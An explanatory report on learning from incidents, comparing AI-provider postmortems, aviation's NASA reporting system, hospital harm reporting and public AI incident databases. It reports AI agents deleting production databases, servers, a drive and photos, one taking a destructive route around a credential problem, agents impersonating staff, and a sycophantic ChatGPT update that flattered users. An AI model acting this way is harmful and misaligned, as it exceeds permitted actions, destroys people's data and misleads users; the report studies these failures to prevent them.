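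Publishing a postmortem does not guarantee that other companies learn from it. In June 2025 Heroku, which hosts other companies' applications, was down for 23 hours. Orosz (2025), in *Why reliability is hard at scale*, traces the outage to an automatic update that restarted a system process and wiped out network routes. A widely discussed 2023 outage at the monitoring company Datadog, which cost it $5 million, had happened in almost the same way. Heroku's own postmortem did not name the operating system involved, so Orosz inferred the likely cause from other sources. Orosz also concedes that no engineering team can keep up with every major outage elsewhere. A three-person company has even less time to read postmortems, which is a reason to have an aggregator read and summarize them.

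### How often people notice first

VOID contains what companies chose to publish. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. In those records, people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents (the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite) and 13.7% of the incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

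"People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so the figure does not show how often customers noticed first. Some of the difference may be because the services were new. 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Monitoring may have improved since early 2024. Even so, Microsoft had far better monitoring than most small developers can afford.

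The researchers then examined a smaller set of severe incidents and sorted each by its main symptom. Slow or failing service accounted for 49.8% and failed deployments for 35.7%. The remaining 14.5% were "invalid inference", meaning that either the service returned a bad answer with no error message or a content filter malfunctioned. Microsoft withheld the number of incidents behind these percentages.

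One symptom often had several possible causes. Strange output could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service. Of the severe incidents, bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, because undoing a recent change or improvising was faster. Another 19.7% ended without intervention. "Resolved" in an incident report may therefore mean only that the symptom stopped.

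In 10% of cases, the fix came from outside Microsoft. For example, its engineers might advise a customer to rewrite a prompt or switch to a more stable model. A small developer is often that customer and has to make the repair itself.

People also matter after an incident has begun. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), Nash selected 189 VOID reports of incidents in which automation, such as load balancing or automatic deployment, played a part. People had to intervene in 75% of these incidents.

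### What model providers have disclosed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users could see this behaviour for themselves, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the parts of the incident that were hidden from them.

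OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial when it tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, which it now calls the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

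In *10 posts tagged “postmortem”*, the software developer Simon Willison compares OpenAI's fuller account of "an AI personality bug" to a good outage postmortem. He had found the company's first explanation, published a few days earlier, "relatively thin". In the fuller account, OpenAI admits that managers had a warning and overrode it, which is more than Crane or Railway admitted about their own decisions. OpenAI does not estimate how many people the update affected, and it calls its account of the causes an early assessment.

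Users complained that Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025, but their descriptions of the problem did not match. According to InfoQ (2025), Anthropic's postmortem identified three overlapping infrastructure bugs. A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong server setting corrupted some output from three models, and a compiler bug affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. Each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, so a customer could have collected hundreds of bad answers without discovering that there were three faults.

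Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation of why its tests missed the problems. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so test scores stayed normal, and privacy controls prevented engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Users who sent their conversations as feedback gave the engineers evidence they could not otherwise examine.

The most detailed example is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. It covers Claude Code (the company's coding agent) and two related products, and traces a month of complaints to three changes.

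| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort reduced from high to medium, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive |
| New instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

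Anthropic quotes the instruction and explains that its staff could not reproduce the second fault at first because two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, had hidden it. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. No customer could have discovered any of this. Anthropic also promises specific remedies, including a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions and gradual releases for risky changes. These remedies have no named owners, unlike the action items in Google's template, and outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic has completed them.

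The postmortem also helps with investigating incidents it does not mention. Anthropic writes that the API was unaffected and that it had fixed all three faults by 20 April. PocketOS was using Cursor, which is not among the affected products, and lost its database on 24 April. An investigator could therefore set the three faults aside as explanations for that loss. A developer whose product used the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, could not set them aside, because Anthropic lists the SDK as affected.

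Anthropic's postmortem came late for people who had spent March wondering whether they were at fault. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that postmortems are necessary but that developers also need a signal during an incident. "Silence" describes two of the three changes well, but Anthropic had announced the first inside the product. Anthropic did better in September 2025, when it posted updates on its status page under *Model output quality* (2025) before publishing that incident's postmortem.

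### Applying the template to a false refund

Suppose the booking company tries to write a postmortem about its chatbot's false promise of a refund. The service stayed up and lost no data, so most of Google's triggers for a postmortem would not apply. The trigger for a monitoring failure would, because a customer discovered the problem. The founders could also decide in advance that any false statement about money requires a postmortem. Model providers have started to widen their own criteria in a similar way. OpenAI now counts hallucination, deception and personality problems among the reasons to block a release.

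The timeline is harder to establish because the incident could have begun when the provider updated the model, when the chatbot gave its first false reply or when the first customer complained. The founders may also ask the chatbot the same question a hundred times and get a correct answer each time. Site reliability engineers also deal with intermittent faults. In the Shakespeare example, the leak normally caused too few failures for anyone to notice, and the engineers found it by reading logs. A chatbot's logs can also preserve the question, the retrieved articles and the reply. But the engineers could then confirm the leak in their code, while the founders have no equivalent code to inspect in the model.

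Small developers also cannot inspect the provider's systems. Google advises teams to include everyone involved in an incident when they write the postmortem, but a three-person company cannot make its model provider's engineers take part. Nash's preference for several contributing factors over one root cause helps here, because the founders can still report that their instructions let the chatbot answer when its search found nothing, and that nobody had tested it on refund questions. Both statements are true whatever happened inside the model. A provider's postmortem might explain what did happen there, but the published examples all followed widespread complaints, and a false policy in one of every 10,000 conversations would probably never lead to one.

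It can also be hard to tell whether an action item has worked. Suppose a new instruction reduces the booking company's false policies from one every five months to about one every two years. The founders could not easily detect the improvement, because even if the instruction had no effect, there would be a 37% chance of five months without a false reply.

SRE does allow for repairs that only reduce a risk. Three years after the disk erasure, Google had a similar accident, and it considers the earlier action items a success because they made the second accident much smaller. Its teams also work with an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure allowed for a service over a given period. Such a budget is easier to accept for slow pages than for false promises that cost a customer €600. For refunds, the founders could have the chatbot pass the question to a person or display a policy they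 wrote themselves. The software would still have to recognise a refund question, but the model would no longer compose the answer.

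## What have aviation and medicine learned from voluntary reporting?

A postmortem can prevent a repeat elsewhere only if it reaches the people who are about to make the same mistake. US airlines had no dependable way to reach those people in 1974. On 1 December that year, the crew of TWA Flight 514 were approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in weather that forced them to fly by instruments. They misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before that altitude was safe. The plane hit Mount Weather, 46 km west of the airport. All 92 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

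Six weeks earlier, another crew had misunderstood the clearance at the same point on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain before landing, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Jackman (2016), in *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*, identifies them as a United Airlines crew. They reported the close call to United, which warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

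United's crew and managers had acted sensibly, but the warning still did not reach the pilots who needed it. Something similar happened at Railway in April 2026, when an employee explained the danger of volumeDelete to one customer eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Their thread was public, unlike United's notice, but nobody had the job of passing the warning on.

### Why NASA receives the reports

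The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. It also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so pilots had good reason not to tell it about their mistakes. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme.

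The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to receive the reports. NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it could not punish pilots. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. The FAA still pays for the system and grants the legal protections, while NASA runs it.

### From a pilot's form to an alert

Suppose a pilot flies a holding pattern in the wrong direction because two official charts disagree. The pilot can report this to NASA on a form, either online or by post. NASA has separate forms for controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, and anyone else who sees a safety problem can also report it. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.

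Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They first look for reports of crimes and accidents, which are not protected. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA leaves the names on these reports and sends those about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and those about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA.

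The analysts assign every remaining report to a broad category and combine reports about the same event into one record. They select some for detailed analysis and code those events with a standard list of terms. At this stage an analyst may phone the reporter, for example to ask which edition of the chart the pilot was using. A call like this would have made Crane's post about PocketOS more useful, because an analyst could have asked what instructions the agent had and where it found the production volume's identifier.

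NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter or the other people involved. It stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report. After that, NASA can't give the FAA the reporter's name, but it also can't ask the reporter follow-up questions. The FAA writes that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

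De-identifying reports can remove too much information. According to the FAA's guide to the data, records in the database omitted the aircraft's make and model until 1995, which would have made it hard to search for problems with one type of aircraft. An AI reporting system would lose equally important information if it removed the model snapshot to protect a developer.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. Urgent alerts are called bulletins and less urgent ones are called notices. NASA discusses some of these alerts with the FAA in a monthly call, but NASA can't order anyone to act. In 2023, NASA sent a notice about two charts that gave different directions for a holding pattern, and an FAA office replied that it expected to correct them by October. After another notice that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking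 that pilots could miss in bad weather.

Anyone can read de-identified reports in a public database or in *Callback*, a monthly newsletter that prints excerpts with lessons for other crews. NASA counts more than 1.5 million reads of the newsletter a year. A pilot who sends in a report can therefore see that people use such reports, even if that one doesn't lead to an alert.

In its first years the system received about 400 reports a month. NASA wrote in April 2026 that the system generally receives more than 10,000 a month and had received more than 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of that month's reports. Private and other general aviation pilots sent 1,418, although many of them have no employer with a safety department.

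NASA credits its Aviation Safety Reporting System with contributing to several major changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. The rule is good evidence that the reports informed policy, but it does not show how much safer they made flying.

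### What a pilot gets for reporting

The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. This protects only the report. If a controller notices the same mistake and tells the FAA, the agency can open a case from the controller's evidence. The pilot can then ask the FAA to waive the penalty, under four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
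- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

The stamped identification strip is the pilot's proof of having filed a report. NASA keeps no copy, so only the pilot can produce it. When the waiver applies, the FAA may still record a violation, but it does not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate.

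The ten-day limit encourages people to report while they still remember the details. The exclusions keep the waiver from protecting reckless pilots, since a deliberate violation never qualifies and a pilot with a recent violation has to wait.

According to AOPA, pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver. This brings in accounts the FAA might otherwise never have seen, but it may also affect what pilots report. The FAA warns that reporters may play down their own fault, although it believes this is becoming less common. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that NASA does not verify reports. Even honest, experienced pilots make mistakes. For example, the FAA says senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

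### How hospitals report

US medicine took a different legal route. Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 to encourage hospitals and other providers to share reports with patient safety organisations. These outside bodies, which the health department lists once they meet certain criteria, collect reports from many hospitals, analyse them together and send back advice. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) oversees them and publishes the "Common Formats", definitions and forms that let them compare reports from different hospitals.

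The Act makes the material that hospitals prepare for these organisations confidential and, with some exceptions, keeps it out of court. A patient who sues can still obtain their medical record. The FAA waives penalties because pilots worry mainly about their certificates, while the Act restricts who can see or use the information because hospitals worry mainly about lawsuits.

This confidentiality also makes the system hard for outsiders to evaluate. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), the health department's inspector general counted how often hospitals reported harm to outside bodies, but had to leave out reports to patient safety organisations because the Act protects them.

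England's National Health Service (NHS) instead set up a single national collection in 2003, the National Reporting and Learning System, for reports that staff had filed at their own hospitals. Most reporting was voluntary, although from 2010 hospitals had to notify the NHS of deaths and severe harm. By the late 2010s the system received about two million reports a year, nearly twenty times as many as NASA received. National staff concentrated on the reports of deaths and severe harm.

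The NHS began replacing its old incident reporting system in 2021 with a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, and closed the old system in 2024. The new service lets staff record risks and examples of good care as well as incidents. The NHS also wanted it to be easier for family doctors and pharmacies to use, since most reports to the old system came from hospitals.

### How much harm staff leave out

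Researchers have to find harm another way to learn what staff fail to report. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started with a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, who had left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers screened the patients' records for signs of possible harm, and doctors then examined 420 cases in detail. They identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient, ranging from temporary harm that needed treatment to death.

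The inspector general's staff described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether any of its incident reporting systems had a record of it. All 189 hospitals that answered had a reporting system. They had captured 40 of the 293 events they answered for (14%), including two of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability. The 14% may be somewhat low, because two years had passed and some hospitals may have lost records or preferred not to release them.

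Hospital administrators thought staff had not recognised most of the unreported events as reportable, sometimes because nobody had made an obvious error, or because the harm was an expected side effect or happened often. They thought staff usually reported events like the others but had missed these. These explanations are the administrators' best guesses, since the inspector general did not ask the nurses and doctors who had not reported the events.

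Reporting varied widely by type of event. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter problems, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection develops over days and can look like part of the patient's illness. The administrators at 34 hospitals with a reported event said they wanted staff to report all harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

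*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records from October 2004. The records came from three large hospitals with strong safety programmes. One method was each hospital's voluntary reporting system, and another was a set of automated checks on the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge.

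With the Global Trigger Tool, the third method, trained reviewers (usually nurses and pharmacists) search patient records for "triggers" such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote. A trigger is a sign of possible harm, so reviewers look more closely when they find one. A doctor then has to confirm each event.

The three methods together found 393 harmful events. The trigger tool found 354, the automated checks found 35 and voluntary reports found four. At one hospital, a separate and more exhaustive review served as a benchmark. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm according to that review, and voluntary reporting identified none.

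Two later studies used the same tool and reached similar results. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Risberg and Sjödahl, 2014) found that staff had reported 6% of the harmful events. Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) estimated that voluntary reports and automated checks together would have revealed less than 5% of those in a large Texas health system.

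| Study | Where reviewers looked | Share of harmful events with a report |
|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 780 Medicare patients across the US | 14% |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 patients at three leading hospitals | 1% |
| Rutberg and colleagues | One university hospital over four years | 6% |
| Kennerly and colleagues | A large Texas health system | Under 5%, including automated checks |

The inspector general's figure is probably higher partly because it included specialised records, such as infection-tracking logs, as well as general incident reports. Three hospitals are also too few to represent a country. But all four results support the same conclusion, and Classen's came from hospitals that had invested unusually heavily in safety.

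The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals missed about half of the events, compared with 86% in the earlier study, but the new figure counts events captured by a wider range of methods. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had definitely captured 94 of 266 events and that another 16% were unclear. They had found 54% of the captured events by reviewing records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. The drop in missed events may therefore be little evidence that staff had become more willing to report.

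Legal requirements did not ensure reporting either. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state systems but reported only five. Some staff had misunderstood the criteria. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, although the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

### Why many reports can lead to little learning

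Aviation and medicine both rely on voluntary, confidential reports, but critics of the medical systems say these systems collect many reports and learn little. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that voluntary reporting in US health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The inspector general's studies also show that little can happen after someone files a report. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after five. In the 2025 study, they investigated 17 of the 48 events for which the inspector general had enough information, and made improvements after 11.

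One explanation is that hospitals and national bodies have too few people to analyse the reports. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year. Two experienced analysts screen each one, and NASA selects only some for full analysis. English staff could not have read two million reports with the same care. In the US study, 16 of the 34 administrators said that reports often needed further investigation before they were useful. The staff responsible for patient safety could not see the information about a quarter of the reported events. This evidence shows that reports were underused, but nobody tested whether more analysts would have made care safer.

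AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports a similar weakness in aviation. In March 2026, an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA lacked an integrated approach to analysing its data on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when they should not be. The FAA is much larger than any AI incident database and has collected such data for many years.

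Feedback may also encourage reporting. Pilots receive a stamped receipt and a newsletter written for them, and occasionally see a problem fixed. A nurse who files a form and hears nothing probably has less reason to file another, but the hospital studies did not measure this. The administrators instead suspected that staff lacked time and assumed a colleague would make the report.

Feedback from incident reports has also changed medical practice. *The Anesthesia Incident Reporting System (AIRS)*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), describes a voluntary system for anaesthetists. Reports alerted the specialty to a complication of ERCP, an endoscopic procedure on the bile and pancreatic ducts. Specialists discussed the case at panels and other meetings, and doctors now commonly use carbon dioxide during the procedure to reduce the risk. Because it has seen few reports in the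 past ten years, the APSF believes the complication has become rarer. But people may also have stopped reporting it, so the change in practice is stronger evidence that the feedback worked than the drop in reports.

Aviation also relies more on independent investigation than medicine does. Dixon and Frase credit transport's investigative boards with finding root causes and turning them into safety measures. The NTSB discovered United's earlier near miss while investigating the TWA crash. Hospitals mostly investigate their own events. England created a national investigator for health care in 2017, modeled partly on its air accident investigators, but such a body can investigate only a few cases.

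NASA does not investigate ordinary reports either, so an independent investigator can't be the whole explanation for its success. A more modest advantage is that each of its alerts goes to someone who can check and fix the problem. The airport can repaint its own marking. A hospital can rewrite its own policy, but it can't redesign a confusing drug label or a faulty pump made by another company.

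The comparison may also overstate how complete aviation reporting is. The FAA acknowledges that NASA receives reports of only a portion of similar events, but doesn't estimate how large that portion is. A careful review of randomly selected flights might show that pilots, too, report only a small share of events. Wei and Heim do cite a study which found that people reported 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft to the FAA's systems. But a bird strike, like a patient's fall, is hard to overlook, so this figure is probably a poor guide to how often pilots report a misread clearance.

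### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The FAA advises against using NASA's reports to work out trends or how common different problems are. The number of reports depends on three things:

number of reports = amount of use × rate of failure × share of failures reported

In aviation, the amount of use could be measured by the number of flights. A reporting system counts only reports, so if they double, there may have been more flights, more mistakes per flight or more willingness to report. Ten of the hospital administrators described the same difficulty with their own data.

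A fall in the number of voluntary reports doesn't necessarily mean that flying has become safer. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 but 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39%, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The number recovered to 106,087 in 2023.

The same problem would affect reports about AI models. Suppose small developers use model A for three million support conversations, and it invents a policy in one of every 10,000. If developers report a tenth of those 300 false policies, an aggregator receives 30 reports. Suppose they also use model B for 500,000 conversations, and it invents a policy in one of every 2,500. If developers report a twentieth of those 200 false policies, the aggregator receives 10 reports. It then has three times as many reports about model A, although model B invents policies four times as often.

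Reports also come only from people who choose to file them. The aggregator can ask providers how many conversations each model handled, but those counts do not show which failures went unreported. The share of failures reported may differ between models because one model's users are more experienced, or because publicity about a failure has led people to look for it. The share can also change from month to month.

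To measure a rate, researchers need to choose cases without knowing whether anything went wrong. The HHS inspector general's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* did this by sampling patients rather than reports, and found that 27% had suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. It could compare the two years because both samples had a known number of patients.

A small developer can sample its own logs in the same way, but it needs a large sample to detect rare failures. If the booking company checks 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no false policy, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. At 2,000 conversations a month, the company would need every conversation from 15 months, and someone would have to compare each reply with its real policies. The model might also change during that time. A provider, or a group of developers using the same model,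 could collect enough conversations much sooner.

A single report is still enough to show that a failure is possible and how it happened. TWA's pilots, for example, could have used United's warning without knowing how many other crews had misunderstood the clearance.

### What carries over to small developers

The hospital studies suggest that a small developer should not wait for complaints and can instead search its logs for triggers, as reviewers do with patient records. For the booking company, these could include a refund the founders paid by hand, a customer who asked for a person immediately after a reply, or an answer about money when the search had found no article. A coding team could look for deletions, restored backups and commands that ran after somebody told the agent to stop. As in a hospital, a trigger would only identify cases that deserve a closer look.

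Small developers could also write a short list of events to report. In 2012 the inspector general recommended that two federal health agencies create such a list and help hospitals use it, because staff often did not recognise harm that seemed normal to them. Developers may make the same mistake. They know that language models sometimes produce false statements, so they may treat a false refund promise as an expected side effect, even when a customer loses €600. The deleted database is easier to notice, as a patient's fall is in a hospital.

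NASA's method of handling reports would also suit AI incidents. An analyst could combine reports from several developers who use the same model, ask them for missing details, and remove their names while keeping the model snapshot in the report. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a de-identified channel of this kind, based partly on aviation's. The alert would then need to reach whoever could fix the problem, which might be the model provider, an application vendor or a host such as Railway.

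The incentive for pilots is much harder to copy. The FAA can suspend the certificate a pilot needs to fly, so a waiver of that penalty is worth the trouble of filling in a form. Small developers don't need a licence to put a chatbot on a website. They are more likely to worry about losing customers, being sued or upsetting the provider they depend on, and a similar waiver would not help with any of these. Private pilots report their mistakes without having a safety department, but they too have certificates to protect.

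Anonymity is also harder to provide for small developers than for flight crews. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so an account of a missed altitude may fit many of them, but a small developer may have the only product of its kind. If a report mentions a support chatbot for yoga studios and a false promise of a refund, the developer's customers and competitors could probably guess who wrote it. An aggregator could replace "yoga studios" with "small businesses" without losing much, but if the failure depended on an unusual feature of the product, omitting that feature from the report would make it much less useful.

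Pilots also share professional training. They were usually in the cockpit when the event happened, and they know which details matter to another pilot, such as the altitude, the wording of the clearance and the stage of the flight. NASA's analysts have the same background. Small developers come from many fields, may not agree on what to call a failure, and usually learn about one afterwards from a customer. The booking company's founders might write only that "the bot made up a refund". An analyst would have to ask which model snapshot produced the reply, what instructions it had, which articles the search returned and whether the company still had the log.

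## What do AI incident databases record, and which failures do they miss?

Unlike NASA's system, which collects reports from people who were there, public databases of AI failures rely mostly on published accounts, usually news articles. A small developer's failure therefore tends to enter one only after somebody has written about it publicly.

Four databases cover many kinds of AI failure: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID).

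### From published account to database record

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also search for events. They rely mainly on news reports, legal claims and other public disclosures, according to Paeth and colleagues. Because experts still disagree about what counts as artificial intelligence, the editors accept or reject reports using "adaptive criteria", a set of rules that keeps growing.

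The database stores its sources separately from its editors' conclusions. In Atherton and McGregor's guide, a "report" is one source, such as a news article, while an incident ID represents the editors' account of the event. A later article about the same event becomes another report under the same ID. The editors write a title and a short description, choose a date, and name the developer, the deployer and whoever suffered harm. They can correct any of these details without changing the articles. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, mentions that editors may revise titles when they review older records.

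If an incident is already in the AI Incident Database, the company's own account of it can appear there as a "response". In one example, the AI Incident Database credits Facebook with clearly describing a manipulation campaign and how Facebook contained it, but points out that Facebook gave no details on preventing another one. Google's senior engineers review draft postmortems in a similar way.

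A published account can also start a new record. In mid-November 2026, the newest report on the AI Incident Database's home page was one that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had published on its own website. AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, had tried to exploit Epoch's site and had impersonated staff. The yoga booking company could also publish an account of its false refund without waiting for a journalist. Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones they were, so nobody can use the report to connect this event with others involving the same model.

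The database also accepts "variants" of known incidents, even if nobody has reported them elsewhere. A developer can submit one only if a matching incident is already on file.

The OECD's monitor uses software for work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. It takes its news from a service called Event Registry, and a language model summarizes each event, classifies it as an incident or a hazard, and gives a reason. Some of the classifications are odd. The model classified as an incident a claim that Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a company's software developers, though the claim is described as unverified and anonymous in the OECD's published reasoning. The monitor also lists as a hazard an article about how people might misuse AI for espionage, disinformation and cyberattacks, although nothing had nearly gone wrong. Anyone looking for near misses among the monitor's hazards would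 have to separate them from general warnings.

Independent researchers run the AIAAIC Repository, which also indexes public reports. AVID collects cases from its users and sorts them into security, ethics and performance. It accepts reports of vulnerabilities and hazards, so before any customer had lost money, the booking company could report that its chatbot answers refund questions without a source.

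| Database | Usual source | Who or what writes the record | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News, court documents, companies' own disclosures | Human editors | Harm and near harm; other risks go in as "issues" |
| OECD monitor | News articles | A language model | Incidents and hazards |
| AIAAIC | Public reports and submissions | Independent researchers | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities |
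| AVID | Submissions from users | Its users and maintainers | Vulnerabilities and hazards |

The databases are hard to combine. Dixon and Frase observe that the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD each developed their own definitions and categories, which makes it hard to compare research based on them.

### What the editors added in 2026

By mid-November 2026, the OECD's monitor held about 19,000 incidents and hazards, while incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. The OECD's total is about ten times larger partly because it includes hazards and because the OECD uses software, which can process far more articles than the AI Incident Database's few editors can.

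The smaller database is growing faster than before. Two editions of Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counted 108 new incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 and 109 from February to April. The next three months brought 148, and the numbering then rose by 210 in about three and a half months.

These figures depend on what the editors search for as well as on how many incidents occur. While following Kosovo's elections, Atherton came across local reports of AI-generated videos and decided to search for earlier ones. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against treating such a cluster as a measure of how often harm occurred there.

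Most of what the editors add has little to do with small developers. From February to April, the largest group was scams using synthetic media, such as fake videos of doctors selling miracle cures, with 22 incidents, and political misinformation and influence operations accounted for 16. Only seven incidents were failures of AI agents or workflow software in ordinary use, including PocketOS. In another, a Claude Code agent reportedly deleted DataTalks.Club's servers, database and saved copies through Terraform, the tool involved in one of the losses at Railway. Google's Antigravity agent reportedly deleted a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a cache, and Claude Cowork allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. Another of the seven was a 13-hour Amazon outage in China. In the remaining two, one agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer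 and another completed a task meant for a newcomer to a project.

### Two records of the PocketOS deletion

Both databases record the PocketOS deletion. The table compares the AI Incident Database's entry with the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

| Field | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 April 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
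| Developers of the AI | Cursor, Anysphere (the company behind Cursor) and Anthropic | Names Anthropic's model and Cursor, without assigning roles |
| Deployer | PocketOS and Jer Crane | PocketOS is named only as the owner of the data |
| Harmed parties | PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses | "Business" and "Consumers" |
| Railway | In the description, and as an "implicated system" | Absent |
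| Cause | An agent used a token with broad access to delete a Railway volume | An agent misinterpreted a routine task |
| Recovery | Railway helped recover the data and improve its safeguards | Absent; the summary reports "significant data loss" |
| Industry | Not given | Real estate; IT infrastructure and hosting |

The editors dated the deletion correctly, although one of their sources did not. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), stored under the record, dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday, but elsewhere puts it on 24 April. The article also predicts that recovery will take weeks, whereas the editors' description mentions that Railway helped recover the data. The OECD's date probably reflects when the news coverage appeared.

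The OECD's account of the cause would mislead a developer trying to prevent a similar loss. In Crane's account, the agent chose a destructive way around a credential problem; it did not misunderstand its task. A developer who read the OECD summary might write clearer task descriptions, while one who read the AI Incident Database would at least know to check their tokens' access rights. The "Real estate" label probably comes from misreading the word "rental".

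The better record still has gaps. All three of its reports are press articles. An editor's note links to Crane's post, but Railway's own account and its explanations of the token types and the missing 48-hour delay are not among the reports. The record lists Railway's API and storage volumes under "AI systems", although neither is one, and doesn't list the company among the parties, so a search for companies involved in AI incidents could miss the firm that made the most important repair.

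The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists the same event under both "Incidents Harmed By" and "Incidents involved as Deployer". This double listing is common for small developers. A small firm that considers itself the victim of its suppliers may dislike being listed as a deployer, but it fits the database's definitions of both categories.

The record also lists "similar incidents", which software selects by comparing texts. For PocketOS, it lists a video game with unbalanced opponents, a security robot that fell into a fountain and the 2016 theft from a cryptocurrency fund called The DAO. It omits the DataTalks.Club deletion, which is in the same database and closely resembles what happened to PocketOS. A developer looking for earlier cases like this one would do better to search for "deleted" and "production".

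### Language models as classifiers

The PocketOS record has machine-generated labels from a set of risk categories developed at MIT. They list the main cause as "AI", the intent as "Unintentional" and the type of risk as "Lack of capability or robustness". None of the labels covers the token's permissions, although Crane and Railway both considered those permissions part of the explanation.

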